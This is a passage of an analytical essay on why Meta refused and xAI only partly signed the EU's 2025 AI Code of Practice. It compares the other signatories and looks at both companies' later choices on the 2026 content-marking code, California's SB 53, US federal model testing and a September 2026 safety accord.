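If Meta had been bargaining over the text of the Code, these concessions should have brought it closer to signing. They may not have been large enough, particularly since other copyright commitments became stricter in the final version. But Meta's language barely changed. It accused the second draft of "overreach" in its private paper, and Kaplan accused the final text of "over-reach" in July, without saying what the experts should still remove. A company that wants to sign and is holding out for a better text would usually say what it still wants changed. Meta's response makes more sense if it was really objecting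 to the Act, or if it had largely made up its mind by February.

### Where cost and politics predict the same decision

Meta's refusal alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations, because a heavy burden, Trump's protection and the hope of delaying the Act are all reasons to refuse. The motives also reinforce each other, since a company that expects the Act to cost it more has more to gain from a delay and from American support.

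The way Meta refused is more revealing. Signing was voluntary, so a company that only disliked the burden could have stayed off the list and said nothing, as most developers did. Meta had Kaplan announce the decision and attack Europe's whole approach to AI. Journalists would probably have asked Meta about it anyway, but it could have answered briefly. The publicity suggests that Meta wanted to influence someone.

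Kaplan's July post seems to have been aimed mainly at Europe. At Munich, he had complained of discrimination against American companies and mentioned Trump by name. In the post, he quoted European businesses and warned of harm to European companies that build on AI models. These arguments are more likely to persuade governments in Paris or Berlin than the White House. Of the political motives, putting pressure on Brussels is therefore better supported than doing Trump a favour.

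It is still unclear how much of a burden the Code would have been for Meta. A company can exaggerate a real burden for political effect, so Meta's use of its refusal in a campaign does not show that the burden was imaginary. But an estimate of the burden should not assume that Meta refused only because of it. The political evidence on xAI is mixed, and the most plausible political influence, Trump's position on copyright, would have pushed the company towards the same choice as the burden of the copyright chapter.

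## Companies that signed, and what Meta and xAI chose later

Other developers also had copyright suits, open models or reasons to court Donald Trump, and most of them signed the Code. If one of these circumstances caused the refusals, it should be more common among companies that refused than among those that signed. Meta's and xAI's later choices provide another check, because between July 2025 and December 2026 both companies had to decide how to respond to codes, agreements and laws that resemble parts of the Code.

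### Nine developers in July 2025

The table shows where the best-known Western developers stood when the Code opened for signature.

| Company | Suits over training data | Open weights | Disputes with European authorities | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (US) | None widely reported | No | Contesting its status as a very large platform | In full |
| Anthropic (US) | Yes | No | None of note | In full |
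| Google (US) | Yes | Smaller models | Provisional findings under the DMA | In full |
| IBM (US) | None widely reported | Yes | None of note | In full |
| Microsoft (US) | Yes | Smaller models | Antitrust case over Teams | In full |
| OpenAI (US) | Yes | No | Privacy fine in Italy | In full |
| Mistral (France) | None widely reported | Some models | None of note | In full |
| Meta (US) | Yes | Yes | Fine under the DMA, open cases under the DSA | Nothing |
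| xAI (US) | None known | An older model | Investigation of X, privacy inquiry | Safety chapter |

Companies sued for copyright infringement over their training data signed the copyright chapter at about the same rate as companies that weren't. Five of the nine companies faced such suits, and four of those five signed the chapter, as did three of the other four.

Anthropic's problem was similar to Meta's but worse. It had downloaded millions of books from shadow libraries. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. On 17 July he let the authors sue on behalf of a class covering up to seven million works. US law sets minimum damages of $750 per work in such cases, so Anthropic could have owed more than $5 billion. On 21 July it announced that it would sign the Code. It settled the suit that September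 for $1.5 billion.

OpenAI and Microsoft also signed, although The New York Times had been suing both since December 2023. Fear of how signing might affect court cases is therefore a poor explanation for Meta's refusal, unless Meta's lawyers were much more cautious than those of the companies that signed.

The table does not measure the burden of respecting opt-outs, which could be heavier for xAI than for OpenAI. xAI was founded in March 2023, and many websites began to block AI crawlers that year. Older developers may already have copied much of the same text. Mistral started a month after xAI and still signed, but as a French company it would have found it harder to argue that EU copyright law did not cover its training, so the copyright chapter probably added less to its duties. The comparison therefore does little to confirm or refute xAI's complaint about copyright.

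IBM and Mistral both signed despite publishing open-weight models, which counts against the idea that the transparency and copyright chapters were unworkable for open developers. Their signatures are weaker evidence about the safety chapter, which applies only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Mistral's most capable open model at the time, Mistral Large 2, has 123 billion parameters. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, it would exceed the threshold if trained on more than about 14 trillion tokens, but Mistral has not disclosed how many it used. Meta was the only company in the table that had published the weights of a model known to exceed the threshold. After signing, Mistral still released the weights of its new flagship, Mistral Large 3, in December 2025.

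All eight American companies operated under the same administration, and most wanted its goodwill. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, as did OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. If Washington's dislike of the Code had given each American developer an even chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all six of Meta and xAI's American competitors would sign would have been (1/2)^6, or 1 in 64. If each had only a one-in-ten chance of refusing, it would have been about 53%. The signatures therefore make strong pressure on the whole industry very unlikely, but they are compatible with weak pressure or a motive specific to Meta.

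Meta and xAI were both in dispute with European authorities, but so were four of the seven companies that signed in full. Two companies picked at random from the nine would both have disputes about 42% of the time (6/9 × 5/8). Google arguably had more cause for resentment than Meta. The Commission had fined it more than €8 billion in three antitrust cases between 2017 and 2019, though a court later annulled one of the fines.

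### Google's reservations

Google's blog post of 30 July 2025, *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, raised concerns about copyright, slow approvals and trade secrets. These correspond roughly to the code's three chapters. Testing a model before release would probably slow approvals, and a developer might fear revealing trade secrets in its documentation. Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* attributes the post to Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs.

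Google nevertheless signed in full, according to MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025). The company wrote in its post that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the early ones. It also promised to work with the AI Office to keep the Code proportionate, so it seems to have seen signing as a way to influence how officials would apply it.

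Google and xAI made similar complaints about copyright but came to opposite decisions. They may have expected different burdens, but the benefits of signing were certainly different for each. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral had European business customers to reassure, while Meta and xAI had few in July 2025.

Having business customers is the only trait considered here that correctly divides all nine companies. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody predicted the match in advance. A trait assigned to each company by coin toss would match the pattern of signatures perfectly, or be its exact reverse, once in 256 tries. Checking 30 unrelated traits would give about an 11% chance of finding at least one such match. Still, there was good reason to expect business customers to matter, since the Commission had offered greater trust as a benefit of signing.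 A low benefit deserves at least as much weight as a heavy burden in explaining why Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only part of the code.

### Other companies that did not sign

No major Chinese developer is on the list of signatories. The Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek as companies that had not signed. They were obviously not trying to please Trump, so a company can have enough reason to stay out that has nothing to do with American politics. Their reasons are harder to identify, but a Chinese company may not want to open its files to a foreign regulator, however light the Code's burden. Alibaba is also an exception to the pattern of companies with business customers signing, because it sells cloud and AI services to companies, including in Europe.

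The comparison between companies sued over copyright and the rest depends heavily on which companies are counted. Two American companies are missing from the European Commission's list of signatories: Nvidia, which makes AI chips and also releases open models, and Midjourney, which makes an image generator. Authors sued Nvidia over training data in March 2024, and Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025. Adding these two lowers the share of sued companies that signed the copyright chapter from four in five to four in seven, while the share among the rest stays at three in four. The explanation from copyright suits then looks slightly better, but only because of two companies whose decision not to sign attracted almost no attention.

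Statistical methods can't reveal much from a sample like this. If even one company signed under the same circumstance as Meta, that circumstance doesn't force companies to refuse, but it may still have influenced Meta.

### Meta signs the content-marking code

Looking at a company's later choices avoids some of these problems, since its founder, lawyers and business stay largely the same. The most useful example is Meta's announcement on Tuesday 28 July 2026 that it was signing the EU's code on marking and labelling AI-generated content. Meta had confirmed the decision earlier that week, according to PPC Land (2026). The European Commission had asked companies that wanted to be on the first list to send their forms by six in the evening on Monday the 27th, so Meta seems to have decided on the last day for joining that list.

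This code helps companies follow Article 50 of the AI Act, which concerns what AI systems produce rather than how developers train them. One section is for providers of generative systems, and PPC Land describes its main demands:

- Images, audio and video need two marks that machines can read, namely digitally signed metadata and a watermark that people cannot perceive.
- Free-form text longer than 200 tokens needs a watermark, although the code admits that this is less reliable for short passages.
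- The provider must offer a free tool for checking whether its system made something, and delete whatever people submit as soon as the check is over.
- By 2 February 2027, the tools of different providers must work together.

The other section covers companies that publish AI content, which must visibly label deepfakes and AI-written text about matters of public interest. By the end of July, about 190 organisations had signed one or both sections. The European Commission (2026) lists Meta under the providers' section only. Microsoft and OpenAI also signed only that section.

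Watermarking text is technically awkward, and a free detection service costs money for as long as it runs. Meta signed this time, but Markus Reinisch, its head of public policy in Europe, warned that a growing number of labels would overwhelm people and create "additional regulatory complexity for providers". Google had given nearly the same warning about complexity and overlapping labels when it signed four days earlier (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*).

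The timing makes this a fairly clean comparison. On 2 August 2026, Article 50 took effect and the Commission gained the power to fine developers under the rules behind the 2025 Code. Both sets of rules have the same maximum fine, and the benefit of signing is much the same, because the European Commission promises in *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) to focus enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code. In the same week, under the same US president, Meta could have signed either code but signed only the newer one.

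A policy of refusing all EU codes on AI cannot explain that. As PPC Land puts it, a company can reject one code and accept the other "without contradiction", and a company with specific objections to the 2025 Code would do so. Under the earlier rule, B + L − C + S must have been positive for the content-marking code and was presumably still negative for every chapter of the 2025 Code. If B and S were about equal for both codes, the difference must lie in L − C, so the 2025 Code had the higher added cost.

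There are some reasons to doubt that last step. Meta had begun labelling AI images in 2024 and belonged to the industry groups that develop such standards, so C was low for reasons unrelated to how demanding the code is. L was also unusually high. PPC Land notes that a company outside the content-marking code must have its methods assessed by separate authorities across the member states, whereas a developer outside the 2025 Code mostly has to satisfy one AI Office. S may have differed too, since Washington had formally protested against the 2025 Code and there is no report of a similar letter about content marking. Signing the older code would also have required Meta to reverse a very public refusal.

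Meta's decision to sign a new EU code still makes US politics a considerably weaker explanation. The administration had not softened towards European digital rules after the summer of 2025. In December 2025 it barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind the DSA, from entering the United States. Meta signed the new code seven months later, which would be an odd choice if its main aim had been to show Washington that it opposed such rules. A narrower political explanation could still hold if Meta avoids only the codes that the White House has attacked by name.

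Meta appears to judge each of the Commission's demands separately and to give way when that is a small burden compared with the alternative, so the idea that it treats them all as one long quarrel fits the evidence even less well. On 10 July 2026, less than three weeks before Meta signed, the Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram broke the DSA because of features designed to keep people using them (Digital Journal, *EU tells Meta to change Facebook, Instagram's 'addictive design'*, 2026). In November Meta settled another DSA case without a fine by agreeing to let Europeans report illegal content in two clicks (Stanciuc, *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*, 2026). Days later the Commission accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements (Digital Journal, *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads*, 2026).

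Meta's choice in July 2026 slightly supports the copyright explanation. If copyright were the reason Meta refused the 2025 Code, we would expect it to accept a code with no terms on training data, and it did. But we would also expect it to accept the 2025 Code's transparency and safety chapters, which have no such terms either, and it has signed neither. The choice therefore suggests that Meta objects to something specific to the 2025 Code, but doesn't show that the objection is about copyright.

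### From Llama to Muse

By then, Meta had also changed how it released its models. In July 2025 it could object that the safety chapter was hard to reconcile with publishing the weights of its best models, but since April 2026 it has kept its flagship models closed. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta released Muse Wonder, its most capable model up to then, on 12 October without saying whether it would ever publish the weights. In September, Meta had not decided whether to open Muse Spark 1.3 either. It has published the weights of a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, which it distilled, or trained to imitate a larger model.

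Constantin writes that this decision determines what Meta must do under the AI Act, because genuinely open models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements. The decision probably matters less for the flagships, because the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Muse Wonder is very likely one of these, so Meta would have to produce the same documents whether its weights were open or closed. The exemption could matter for the 30-billion-parameter model.

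Open weights are a much weaker explanation for why Meta had still not signed the safety chapter in September 2026, five months after it stopped releasing the weights of its flagship models, but they may still matter. A company that has not decided whether to publish its weights may want to avoid promises that would make publishing them harder. Five months is also not very long for a large company to reconsider a decision when nobody is forcing it to.

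Closed models also made signing more valuable to Meta. Developers use Muse Wonder through a programming interface that Meta runs, and the model powers the paid version of Meta's agent. Meta is therefore gaining the kind of business customers whose absence helped explain its refusal in 2025. If Meta stayed out mainly because signing offered little benefit, the case for signing should have grown stronger during 2026. The fact that Meta still has not signed weakens this explanation too, but only slightly so far, because the business is new.

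### Safety promises in the United States

The work the safety chapter requires is a less convincing reason for Meta's refusal because Meta did not avoid similar work in the United States. In 2026 it faced three such demands there: a state law, a White House request and a voluntary accord.

The law is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and with each new model they must publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes human control. Developers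 can be fined up to $1 million per violation, compared with a maximum of several billion for Meta under the AI Act.

The White House's request concerned testing. On 5 May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before and after release (Digital Policy Alert, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, 2026). Developers may provide versions with reduced safeguards or none. On 2 June, an executive order invited developers to submit their most advanced models for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. OpenAI and Anthropic already worked with the government on such tests. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report that officials had been emailing Meta to ask for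 its models, and that Meta was the only major US developer that had not agreed.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Elon Musk for xAI, signed a two-page accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards and best practices. *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (Euronews, 2026) stresses that the accord has no legal force.

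| | EU safety chapter | SB 53 | Federal testing | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety framework | Yes, sent to the AI Office | Yes, published | No | No |
| Outsiders test the models | Yes, before and after release | No, but developers must disclose any such tests | Yes, the government | Outsiders check the company's controls |
| Rule against releasing a model that is too risky | Yes, by criteria the company must justify | Only if the company's framework has one | No | No |
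| Deadline for reporting incidents | Two to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | None known | None |
| Role for the board | Yes | Must describe how it governs risk | No | Yes |

Each part of the safety chapter has a rough American counterpart, except for a release rule that a regulator can question. This overlap does not necessarily make the Code cheaper to sign. Suppose that following the safety chapter costs Meta 100 and complying with Article 55 another way costs 80. If work that Meta must do for California anyway covers 50 of the cost in both cases, the remaining costs are 50 and 30, and signing still adds 20. The added cost falls only if the California work also covers something that the chapter requires and Article 55 does not, such as fixed deadlines for incident reports. SB 53 makes it harder to argue that Meta lacked the staff or the methods to follow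 the chapter, but it has little effect on whether to sign.

Meta's slowness over federal testing is more informative, because outside testing is probably the most expensive requirement in the safety chapter. A company that had refused the Code to please the White House should have been among the first to agree to a White House request, but Meta was the last. A company that disliked having outsiders test its models might well resist both the Code and federal testing.

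As an illustration with invented numbers, if the two explanations start out equally likely, and a company eager to please Washington would have a 10% chance of being the last holdout while a company averse to outside testing would have a 30% chance, the evidence favours aversion to testing by three to one. Its probability then rises from 50% to 75%. That is a moderate shift, and the true ratio may be lower. Meta had released the first of its new flagships only in April, so it had less reason than OpenAI to have such an agreement in place. Meta may also have been close to signing, since Hale quotes the words "We hope to sign the agreement soon", apparently Meta's. By 4 August Meta was at the White House with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia to discuss a framework for such reviews, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). It is unclear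 whether Meta later signed its own testing agreement.

The September accord is slight evidence against the view that Meta is averse to testing, because Meta promised in it to bring in an outside auditor, which it had never promised Brussels. But any company present would have found it awkward not to sign a two-page text with the president, so the signature is almost equally likely under either explanation. If a company eager to please would sign 95% of the time and one averse to testing 75% of the time, the odds in favour of aversion fall from 3 to about 2.4. The auditor's job is also easier for a company to accept, because the auditor checks whether the company's controls work, whereas the Code requires outsiders to examine each risky model and lets them publish what they find.

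These choices fit a company that will do safety work and even let some outsiders examine it, but resists doing so on a regulator's terms. Accepting those terms is a real burden of the safety chapter, separate from the work of testing.

### xAI's choices outside the Code

xAI's record is more consistent. It accepted the safety chapter in 2025, federal testing in May 2026 and the accord that September. It took a different line on rules about data. On 29 December 2025 xAI sued California over AB 2013, the law on disclosing training data, and the next day it revised its safety framework to comply with SB 53. Both are Californian laws, and both took effect on 1 January. xAI fought one and adapted to the other within two days.

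That contrast makes it more likely that xAI's split decision on the Code reflected a lasting preference for tolerating safety rules and resisting rules on training data. Hostility to Europe does not explain the contrast. It does not look like simple opportunism about fines either, since the penalties under SB 53 are tiny for a company of xAI's size. Because AB 2013 concerns only disclosure, the contrast does not show whether xAI objects more to respecting opt-outs or to revealing its sources. Musk's public reputation explains the contrast as well as the company's costs do, since a man known for warning about AI would want his company to be seen accepting safety rules in California too.

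Only xAI's choice on the content-marking code fits this account poorly. That code has no terms on training data, so a company with only that objection might have signed it, but xAI is not on the Commission's list of signatories. Amazon and IBM are not on it either, though both signed the 2025 Code in full. xAI may have stayed out because of the cost of marking Grok's output, because relations had worsened further after the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, or because it saw little point in signing. Its absence is weak evidence that xAI avoids EU commitments unless they concern safety.
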